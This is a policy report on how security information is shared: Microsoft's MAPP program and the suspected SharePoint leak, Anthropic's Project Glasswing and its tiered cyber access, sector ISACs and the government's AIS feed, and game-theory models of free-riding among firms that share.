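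In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and breached more than 400 government agencies and corporations, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. Microsoft blamed state-sponsored Chinese hackers for at least some of the attacks, and the Chinese government denied involvement.

The evidence for a leak is mostly timing. Microsoft notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Those dates were 14 days, five days and one day before Patch Tuesday on July 8. This fits the schedule Dustin Childs of ZDI described in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, in which the first notices go out two weeks before the patches. Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7. A member notified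 that day would have had only hours to pass on the details, so if someone in MAPP did leak them, an upper-tier member seems more likely.

Childs and several other experts thought a MAPP leak was the best explanation. But someone had discovered the bug in May, so people outside the program also knew of it. A Microsoft spokesperson said there were "multiple working theories on the cause", and the company did not disclose what its investigation found.

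### Microsoft's response

Microsoft restricted some MAPP members' early access without proving a leak. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's report, the restrictions applied to members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. A 2021 Chinese law gives companies and researchers 48 hours to report any vulnerability they identify to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Affected members would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, only a general written description at the same time as the patches. Microsoft's current rules give them that description six hours before the patches.

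A member with six hours' notice can wait until the patch is out to report a vulnerability and still comply with the Chinese law. Microsoft had been giving some members five days' notice, which meant the law required them to report vulnerabilities before the patch was released. Microsoft's decision to stop sharing the code also matters, because a member could always report sooner than the law requires.

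Some critics wanted Microsoft to go further, including a writer at Security Conversations who called for it to suspend MAPP's top two tiers and rewrite the rules. The writer also objected to Microsoft shipping exploit code "as part of some secretive program", and had heard vendors complain that Microsoft used membership to pressure them into playing down attacks on Windows.

There are also reasons to keep Chinese companies in MAPP. Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos told Bloomberg in 2021 that Microsoft also used the program to its advantage, and the Bloomberg report said that expelling members from countries not aligned with the US would hurt Microsoft's intelligence gathering. Microsoft had named the Chinese company Qihoo 360 among MAPP's top contributors in 2019, then removed it a year later after the US put export controls on it. Microsoft also had customers to protect in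 China, which brought in about 2% of its global sales.

Chinese firms still belong. In November 2026 Microsoft's public list of partners included at least ten of them, among them Alibaba and Baidu.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* recipients keep the secret that year is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^*n*. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for recipients with a 0.1% chance of leaking.

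| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak a year, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

A company can therefore share with 200 very careful recipients at the same risk as with 20 ordinary ones, if it can identify the careful ones. If each of 200 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking, the company should expect a leak and plan for it.

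MAPP's record gives a rough idea of the true leak rate. The program had 81 members in 2021. Assuming it had about 80 throughout its first 17 years gives 1,360 member-years. With one proven leak, the rate is about 0.07% per member per year. Including the two suspected leaks raises it to about 0.2%. For a program with 81 members, those rates imply a yearly chance of at least one leak of roughly 6% or 16%. Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out unnoticed leaks and MAPP may well have had fewer members in its early years.

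The assumption that all recipients are equally likely to leak is also unrealistic. If 99 members each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 55%. Removing that one member lowers it to about 9%. So a company may reduce the risk more by finding and removing its riskiest recipient than by cutting the list in half.

Members' decisions are also not independent, because a government may give the same order to every member under its authority. Expelling one member for a leak would then do little about the others. It therefore makes sense that Microsoft's 2025 restriction applies to every member under a disclosure law, whether or not Microsoft suspects that member of anything.

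A company can also reduce the harm from each leak by sending a written description instead of working code, or by giving less advance notice. It can watermark each release with a distinctive feature that helps investigators trace a leaked copy. TechCentral reported that Microsoft had used watermarks in the past and could bring them back.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was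 in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic expected that other companies would soon have models this capable, and that some might release them without safeguards. It therefore gave the model to the people who maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software first. The 11 launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

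Microsoft decides who is in MAPP, but in Glasswing it was a member receiving access. MAPP members get information about individual flaws, which they keep, while Glasswing members get to use a model that stays on servers Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Anthropic can end a member's access at any time, but the member keeps whatever it has found. Those findings could include flaws in open-source software that thousands of others run, and a list of them would be as dangerous in attackers' hands as anything Microsoft sends out.

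Anthropic had the same problem with its own findings, so for many flaws that did not yet have a patch, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can reveal the details, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. A match proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw when it published the hash, and the hash alone does not help attackers.

Project Glasswing's first rules limited what partners could tell outsiders, and in May 2026 lawmakers and others argued that this put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed the rules so that partners could share key information outside the program. Microsoft faces less of this pressure because the details it shares early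 stop being secret on Patch Tuesday, when everyone can get the fix. A flaw found by a Glasswing partner may affect software that many companies use, and there is no fixed date for telling the others.

### The dispute over added organizations

On June 2 Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity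 program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Fortune's *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave US officials this list when it had 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. That makes about 160, close to the number Anthropic announced.

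One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that Anthropic was asked to cut off a global telecommunications firm and quickly did so. Other news accounts suggested that the firm was SK Telecom, whose parent group said there was no basis for linking it with China. No evidence has come out that the firm misused the model.

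It is unclear whether Anthropic needed approval for the extra organizations or was consulting the government only as a courtesy. The two sides may well have understood the arrangement differently. The Post reported that the longer list and the Korean company damaged trust between Anthropic and US national security officials, and that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

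Officials seem to have worried more about one member and who controlled the list than about its length. By the arithmetic above, going from 50 recipients to 200 greatly raises the chance of a leak, but one new member with divided loyalties could matter more than the other 149. The government may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked on the member officials worried about, which is a good argument for letting it check names. It is a weaker argument for a veto, since officials could also use one to punish a company they disliked, and the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

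The members then discovered that their access depended on that relationship. The government's June export controls, which shut down Fable 5, also covered Mythos 5, a newer model that a few Glasswing partners had received three days before the order. Anthropic switched Mythos 5 off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access for a set of US organizations on June 26, while foreign partners and other American ones had to wait. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. A hospital or power company that had built its security work around the model had no control over when it lost or regained access.

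### Where the schemes stand in late 2026

Anthropic then moved from a list of chosen partners towards a program that defenders can apply to join. In August it widened access to Mythos 5 through security companies' products and set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits for defenders, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On October 6 it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security teams use less capable models with weaker safeguards.

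Ordinary users still get what Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls "conservative cyber safeguards", which block most cyber work. Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers, whose terms appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, building exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
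| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

All three include Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, so the written procedure for the most sensitive access now includes the government's role in vetting, which caused so much trouble in June.

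The Red Team tier admits the kind of company that MAPP excludes. Microsoft can exclude makers of attack tools because MAPP members only need to block attacks. Anthropic's members need to find flaws before attackers do, which is the work penetration testers do for a living. Anthropic therefore has to judge whether a tester is honest. It asks testing firms for proof such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. Individuals who apply for the Defense tier show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie.

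Other rules limit how far access can spread. Approval covers work on the member's own systems, and a firm must apply separately to use the models for clients. If it gets approval for a managed service, its clients never prompt the model and see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Members in the upper two tiers must run background checks and use company-controlled devices, although they attest to these controls themselves.

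Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for Mythos or Fable models can use the program internally without any retention. Anthropic can look at how the other members use the model, which gives it a better chance of catching misuse than Microsoft has. MAPP members send Microsoft reports, but Microsoft can't see what they do with its material in private.

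OpenAI also runs a trusted-access scheme for cyber defenders. Around the time Glasswing expanded in June, it had introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialized for cybersecurity, and begun testing it with selected partners, according to Analytics Insight. Anthropic instead gives members its general models and applies more or fewer safeguards depending on their tier. A separate cyber model may be simpler to keep away from ordinary users. With tiers, a developer can offer a new model to approved members without vetting them again, but a mistake in the settings could expose the model's full abilities to the wrong customer.

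Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. People had rated more than 33,000 of these critical or high in severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because its figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

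A defender is safer only once someone has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and on October 8 it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). It started offering free scans to open-source projects and on-site engineers to the people who defend power grids and water systems. Patching is easier under MAPP, because Microsoft has already written the patch by the time members hear of the flaw. Glasswing's partners often have to write the patch themselves, and they may not have long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, a period that began in December 2026.

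## How sector information-sharing centers work

Microsoft and Anthropic each sit at the center of their early-access programs because they own what defenders want. In a sector like banking, any bank may be the first to see a new attack, so no single company has the information. Banks pool their warnings through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC).

### A government idea, left to companies to design

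The idea for sector information-sharing centers came from Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton issued in May 1998 to protect critical infrastructure such as power, banking and telecommunications. The accompanying white paper (Clinton Administration, 1998) directed officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of that infrastructure to create a center. It left the companies to decide the center's design and its relationship with the government.

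The white paper suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model, which exchanges data widely with private and non-federal bodies. A center built that way would have technical expertise but no regulatory power or law enforcement role. It would record what normal activity looks like, keep a library of past incidents, and remove sensitive details from reports before passing them on.

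The same directive expanded an FBI operation into the National Infrastructure Protection Center, which would issue warnings and investigate crimes. A company that reported a break-in to an ISAC was therefore talking to its own industry's staff, rather than to investigators as it would be at the FBI's center.

The white paper describes a single center, but each sector formed its own. Financial companies set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999. Telecommunications companies adapted an existing body, which became their ISAC in early 2000, according to NSTAC, a committee that advised the president on telecommunications.

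### Who belongs to FS-ISAC and what they see

FS-ISAC has two main tools. Share holds its alerts and reports, and Connect is a private chat service. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in force since 2022, define four kinds of participant:

| Participant | Who qualifies | Share | Connect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member | Regulated financial firms and their trade associations | Yes | Yes |
| Managed security provider | Companies that run security for financial firms | Yes | No |
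| Vendor | Sellers of security products and services | No | No |
| Critical-notification participant | US community institutions and credit unions with under $1 billion in assets that choose this option | No, only critical warnings | No |

Regulators and supervisors can't use FS-ISAC's channels, with a narrow exception for authorized staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own networks. FS-ISAC also runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and regulators.

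FS-ISAC sets each member's annual dues according to the firm's exposure to cyber risk, judged by criteria such as assets, revenue and clearing customers. The dues put each member in one of nine tiers, and the tier determines how many staff can log in to Share and which other services the firm gets.

A bank that reports a breach may worry that rivals will use the news to win its customers, so FS-ISAC leaves the source's name off every alert in Share unless the source agrees to be named. FS-ISAC's systems still check who sent each report, so an outsider would find it much harder to plant false reports in Share than on VirusTotal.

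A bank that receives a puzzling anonymous alert doesn't know whom to call, and it can't tell whether the alert came from a large bank with a skilled security team or a small one that may have misread its logs. It has to rely on FS-ISAC's staff to have assessed the source's reliability.

### From one bank's attack to another bank's firewall

Suppose an employee at Bank A opens an email attachment that installs malware. The malware contacts a server at the address 203.0.113.25 and downloads a second file. Bank A's security team disconnects the computer and records the server's address, the second file's hash and the email's subject line. Security staff call such clues indicators of compromise.

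The team enters the clues into Share with a short account of what happened. FS-ISAC's software checks that the report comes from a member, extracts the indicators and checks them against commercial services and earlier reports. An analyst in its Global Intelligence Office then assesses the submission. If two other banks reported the same server that week, for example, the analyst can write an alert describing a campaign against banks, which Bank A could not have known about from its own case.

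The alert goes out without Bank A's name to preset groups, which FS-ISAC may define by tier, region or shared interest. Bank B's team reads it and searches its own records for the server. If no legitimate business uses that address, the team blocks it at the firewall. If the records show that one of Bank B's computers contacted the server yesterday, the alert came too late to prevent a break-in but has helped the team discover it.

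Bank B's new rule may not work for long, because an attacker can rent another server within minutes. Similarly, a hash stops matching once the attacker alters the file. FS-ISAC also accepts detection rules in formats such as YARA, which describe patterns inside a file and can therefore catch altered copies. It invites members to submit lessons learned from past incidents too, and these probably stay useful the longest.

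FS-ISAC tries to keep this system for news that members can't get elsewhere. Information from the public internet does not count as a member submission unless the member can link it to something that happened at its own firm. Members can discuss public news in Connect instead.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Bank A might be happy for other banks to know about the server but not want the story to reach a newspaper. It can limit how far the information travels with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of color labels that security teams use well beyond banking. FS-ISAC's rules define them as follows:

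| Label | Who may receive the information |
| --- | --- |
| Red | Only the recipients the source specified |
| Amber | Staff in the recipient's organization who need it, and contractors who are bound to confidentiality and need it to protect that organization |
| Green | Peers, trusted government bodies, infrastructure partners and contractors, but not through public channels |
| White | Anyone |

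FS-ISAC treats unlabeled information as amber, so a member that forgets to choose a label does not expose itself. Under that label, Bank B could give the server's address to the company that manages its firewall, but not to a friend at a hospital that may be facing the same attackers.

The current version of the protocol replaces the white label with "clear" and adds one called amber+strict. Enel CERT's *Traffic Light Protocol*, a guide from an energy company's security team, recommends amber+strict when sharing outside the organizations involved would put their privacy, reputation or operations at risk.

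No technical control stops recipients from ignoring the labels, so FS-ISAC relies on its membership agreement, which binds members to the red and amber limits even after they leave. It passes members' information to government partners only with the source's explicit permission, and it withholds the source's name.

### STIX and TAXII

Bank B's team could copy addresses from alerts into its firewall by hand, but this is impractical when there are thousands. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard format that lets one company's software read another's warnings. Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is the standard way to send them.

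In STIX, a warning is a set of linked records. Bank A's server might look like this, in simplified form:

| Part of the record | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Type | Indicator |
| Pattern | Network traffic to 203.0.113.25 |
| Valid from | The date Bank A saw the attack |
| Marking | TLP amber |
| Relationship | "Indicates" a second record, which describes the malware |

A TAXII server stores these records in collections. Bank B's software connects at regular intervals, requests any records added since it last connected, and can turn each one into a blocking rule. The relationship and expiry date are optional, and if contributors leave them out, the feed is a list of addresses with no explanation of why they are listed.

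FS-ISAC offers members two automated feeds, one using STIX/TAXII and one through MISP, a free sharing platform. It closes feed accounts that go unused for 90 days, which suggests that some firms ask for a feed and never connect it.

### The government's automated feed

The US government tried to do this on a national scale in 2016, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes indicators and defensive measures between federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it.

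The department's inspector general has audited the service repeatedly. The yearly figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
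| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared indicators depends little on the number of participants. Participation halved between 2020 and 2021, but volume fell by only 18%. The next year, participation fell by 10% but volume fell by 92%, mostly because one federal agency that had been sharing about nine million indicators stopped. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted the auditors as saying the agency had unspecified security concerns.

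The recovery in 2024 also came from one source, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passed on data from its customers. It supplied more than four million entries to each of two collections, making up 89% of the one open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies. Without the platform's entries, the 2024 total would have been under 2.3 million. Many of them may have been the same indicators counted in both collections.

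CISA did little to recruit or keep participants, and the auditors blamed this for part of the decline. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant it had in 2024.

DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress on the quality of the service's information in 2019 and 2020, while participation and volume were both rising. According to the audit, as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*, information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". DHS OIG (2020) had urged CISA to hire more staff for training and outreach.

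For the 2025 report, auditors approached 135 AIS participants. Only ten replied, all private companies, and they called AIS useful. Participants who value AIS are probably more likely to answer questions about it, so this is weak evidence that the other 125 felt the same.

The Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) to receive cyber threat indicators in 2023 and 2024, according to the intelligence community inspector general's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). In May 2024, the Treasury launched its own feed for financial institutions, with sources chosen to suit them.

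The joint report also describes CISA systems that defended networks with classified indicators. CISA shut them down in December 2023 and moved to an unclassified service, having concluded that the classified indicators' successes didn't justify their cost in technology and staff. The government may still hold back its best warnings, as companies often assume.

### How little different feeds overlap

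Li and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared a wide range of public and commercial threat feeds and found that most had little in common. If a few good feeds together listed most current threats, they should contain many of the same entries, so a company probably can't get that coverage from only a few.

*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators from two leading vendors of expensive commercial services with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Because the two vendors might have been watching different attackers, the study also looked at 22 groups that both claimed to track. The average overlap was still only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator did appear in both vendors' feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other on average.

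Attackers can change servers in minutes, so a month is a long time. The low overlap suggests that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do. That is a reason to want reports directly from victims, which ISACs collect, but neither study shows that an ISAC's feed has better coverage.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. Gaps in coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected, because they were short of analysts' time. They preferred a few relevant warnings that fitted into their work. AIS was weakest at providing these, but its auditors' headline figure, the number of indicators shared, does not measure relevance or fit.

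### What the stronger centers have

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of sharing centers. Inspectors general publish AIS's failures, but FS-ISAC is a private body without an inspector general, so its problems are harder to see. Still, the two differ in ways that plausibly explain why companies would share more with one than the other.

FS-ISAC members meet repeatedly, on regional threat calls held twice a month and at conferences, exercises and working groups. Regional threat intelligence committees set the official threat level for their region, and FS-ISAC considers how much candidates have shared when it chooses committee members. A security chief who receives information but never shares any will eventually become known for it. Such reputations are hard to create among participants in an automated feed.

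Members of a sector center also resemble each other. A trick that fools one bank's payment staff will probably work on another's, so an alert from one is likely to matter to the rest. AIS serves federal agencies, city governments, manufacturers and foreign partners, and any one indicator is irrelevant to most of them. The Treasury's decision to build a separate feed for banks also suggests that sharing works better among similar organizations.

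As the interviewees explained, staff who add context save members work. FS-ISAC's analysts check each submission and connect it with others, so members do not each have to do this themselves. A center without such staff sends raw material to hundreds of firms, and each has to sort it.

Distance from regulators makes members less afraid that a report will lead to a fine. The Frontier Model Forum worries that companies will say less if sharing can trigger a reporting duty, and this concern applies equally to banks. But with that distance, supervisors may not learn about weaknesses that their rules could fix. *AI Integrity* recommends an ISAC for AI developers that would be set up through DHS and connect them with national security agencies, which would put it closer to the government than FS-ISAC is.

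One Department of Energy program relies less on companies' willingness to write reports. Devices at the edge of their networks collect indicators automatically, and the program sends its findings back to industry. A company has to agree only once, when it joins. This works for network traffic, which a machine can record, but not for accounts like Bank A's of how an employee was fooled.

### Small members and lost funding

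Sharing centers attract three common complaints: that many read and few contribute, that there is too much noise, and that small members get poor service. AIS is the clearest example of the first two. The third shows in the benefits that FS-ISAC listed for 2025:

| | Tier 8 (lowest) | Tier 6 | Tier 4 | Tier 2 | Top tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logins to Share | 1 | 4 | 25 | 75 | Unlimited |
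| Twice-monthly threat calls | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated feeds | No | Extra cost | Extra cost | Included | Included |
| Can join a threat intelligence committee | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A credit union in the lowest membership tier gets one login and no automated feed, so when the employee who has the login is on vacation, nobody there can read the alerts. Firms in this tier also have the smallest security teams, so they most need someone else to do the analysis.

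Larger members pay more and presumably supply most of the reports. FS-ISAC also has a council for community banks and credit unions, with monthly meetings and reports written for institutions of their size (FS-ISAC (2021)). But a small bank that can't join the calls misses much of the repeated contact that makes people willing to share.

The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which relied on federal money and did not charge state and local governments. The federal government ended that funding in September 2025, and MS-ISAC then began charging membership fees. A large state can afford such a fee, but a small town with one IT employee may not be able to.

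Governments could pay for MS-ISAC membership from a federal cybersecurity grant, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. But by September 2026 the grant program also needed to be restored, and this was the top request to Congress from the association of state technology chiefs, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (2026). In June, Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill to fund the center directly again, as reported in GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026).

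The legal protections for companies that share threat information are also temporary. They come from a 2015 law that Congress has kept in force with short extensions, the latest of which expires on December 11, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities want lawmakers to extend the law to 2035. CISA said in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close AIS if the law expired, but its officials expected companies to share less.

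## Free-riding and the rules used against it

FS-ISAC relies largely on reputation to get its members to contribute, and CISA's automated feed lacks even that incentive. Security vendors went further and wrote rules that cut off companies that take information without sharing any. A small game-theory model helps explain why they needed such rules, and why rules alone can't get a sharing group started.

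### Ten firms with one report each

Suppose ten firms each hold one security report. A firm loses 3 by sharing its report, counting the staff time to remove customers' details, a lawyer's review and the embarrassment of admitting to an attack. Each of the other nine firms gains 1 from reading it. If all ten share, each firm gains 9 and loses 3, for a net gain of 6.

If one firm holds back while the rest share, it still reads nine reports and gives up nothing, so it nets 9. Holding back is better by 3 whatever the others do. If every firm follows its own interest, nobody shares and they all get 0.

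Now add a rule that firms lose the feed if they don't contribute:

| Other firms sharing | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from holding back, no rule | Payoff from holding back, with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Under the rule, a firm does better by contributing once at least four others do. If all ten share, none has a reason to leave, so the rule can sustain a group that is already large enough. But it can't start one, because the first firm to share would lose 3 and have nothing to read.

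In general, a firm contributes when *k* × *g* exceeds *c*, where *k* is the number of other contributors, *g* is the gain from each report and *c* is the cost of sharing. Firms need a minimum number of other contributors because the cost is fixed. If sharing instead cost a third of a point per recipient, perhaps because each recipient might leak the report, a firm would gain from sharing with a single partner. So the costs that most hinder a new group are probably the ones that don't depend on its size, such as legal agreements and software.

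VirusTotal already had dozens of engines when it introduced its 2016 rule, but the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), a non-profit through which security companies share threat intelligence, had to recruit its first contributors. According to Unit 42's *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, four competitors (Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec) began it in 2014 with a handshake agreement. Because they joined at about the same time, none of them had to contribute alone for long.

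Frontier AI has few developers, which makes critical mass harder to reach. With the same invented numbers, a group of six, the size of the Frontier Model Forum, would net each member 2. If two members left, the other four would only break even, and if a third left, the rest would have a reason to leave too. A group this small needs each report to be more valuable or easier to share.

### When sharing replaces a firm's own spending

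A firm has to spend money to learn anything worth sharing, and it may spend less once others share with it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this with two firms. Each firm sets its security spending to minimize the sum of that spending and its expected losses from a breach. When one firm shares, part of its spending protects the other firm too.

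The model's assumptions make sharing as easy as possible. Sharing itself costs nothing, and neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out such rivalry to look for subtler obstacles.

In the simplest version, a dollar of protection from the partner replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending:

*x₁* = *x₁\** − *θ₂x₂*

Here *x₁* is what firm 1 spends, *x₁\** is what it would spend alone, and *θ₂* is the share of its security information that firm 2 passes on. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends $6.67 million and gets $3.33 million worth of protection from its partner, so it is as secure as before and saves a third of the cost.

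If firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 gets no help and goes back to spending $10 million. Firm 1 still benefits from half of that spending, so it needs to spend only $5 million. Breaking the agreement saves it another $1.67 million, even though sharing was free. Firm 2 loses nothing by stopping too, and then both spend $10 million again. Gordon and colleagues prove that if firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is no sharing.

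Sharing can also make the firms more or less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that stands to lose 100 from a breach spends 9 on security when acting alone and faces a 10% chance of a breach. If its partner shares information worth 3, the firm cuts its spending to 4 and the chance of a breach falls to 5%. In another example, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than the increase in its expected loss.

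That second case is a worry for frontier AI. The model includes only the firm's own losses, but much of the harm from a misused AI system would fall on people who are neither its developer nor its customers. Developers that pooled jailbreaks and then cut their red teams could save money while the public became less safe.

### When sharing adds to it

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached nearly the opposite result by adding customers. In their model, two firms with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Customers trust a firm more when they know it learns from its rival, so sharing increases demand for the rival's product.

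Sharing can still benefit the first firm, because a rival with more demand can charge more, and then the first firm doesn't have to cut its own price so hard. Up to a point, this benefit outweighs the risk of sharing, which in this model is that news of a firm's breaches leaks and drives customers away. Leaks were a concern at the time. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, claiming that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties that included potential competitors.

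In this model, when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. Firms also share more if they are larger or if their products are closer substitutes. If one firm commits to sharing before the other decides, both share more than if they had decided at the same time. A large company that publicly commits to contributing might therefore help a new group reach critical mass, because its commitment gives others a reason to follow.

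The result depends on sharing raising demand. If sharing puts customers off, neither firm shares anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that firms share less when security costs rise with sales and shared information lowers the rival's cost per sale, because a rival with lower unit costs can cut its prices.

Frontier developers may face this last problem. A safety classifier typically runs on each request, so a developer that gave away a cheaper way to run one would lower its rivals' costs on every sale. Jailbreaks seem easier to share, since learning of one mostly makes a rival's product safer rather than cheaper. But a list of jailbreaks can substitute for a red team's work, the kind of substitution that Gordon and colleagues model. Whether sharing would replace developers' own safety spending probably depends on how much their customers care about safety and whether they can see it. Both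 papers are theoretical and call for empirical studies of how sharing organizations behave.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance's points

Under the Cyber Threat Alliance's first rule, a company could join only if it was able to share at least 1,000 new malware files a day, not counting files already on VirusTotal, SecurityWeek reported. But attackers were creating about a million unique pieces of malware a day, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, so a member could meet its quota with a tenth of a percent of them. The founding companies' chief executives met in June 2015 to rethink the arrangement.

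By 2017 the alliance had replaced the quota with points, as its president, Michael Daniel, explained in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). Members earn five points for each observable, such as a malicious file, web address or IP address, that the alliance has not seen before. They earn ten for each piece of context, such as which group is probably behind the attack or which industry it targets. Every member must earn at least 10,000 points a day.

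There are several ways to reach the minimum:

| What a member submits | Points for each | Number needed per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New observable, no context | 5 | 2,000 |
| New observable, one piece of context | 15 | 667 |
| New observable, three pieces of context | 35 | 286 |

A member whose analysts explain what they found can therefore send about a seventh as many observables as one that sends a bare list.

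Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) says that the alliance expels members that don't contribute. The founders had seen other exchanges in which large companies supplied most of the intelligence and smaller ones mostly consumed it, which caused resentment. Expulsion is a serious penalty because the feed is useful. Many members found that 40–50% of the shared data was new to them, and one shared sample let a member protect 29 organizations before attackers reached them. These figures come from a founding member promoting the alliance, so they probably describe its better results.

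As a milder incentive, the alliance also planned to give greater access to members that contributed more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Check Point, Cisco Join Cyber Threat Alliance*. This addresses a problem with a fixed minimum, which gives a member no reason to send more once it has earned its 10,000 points.

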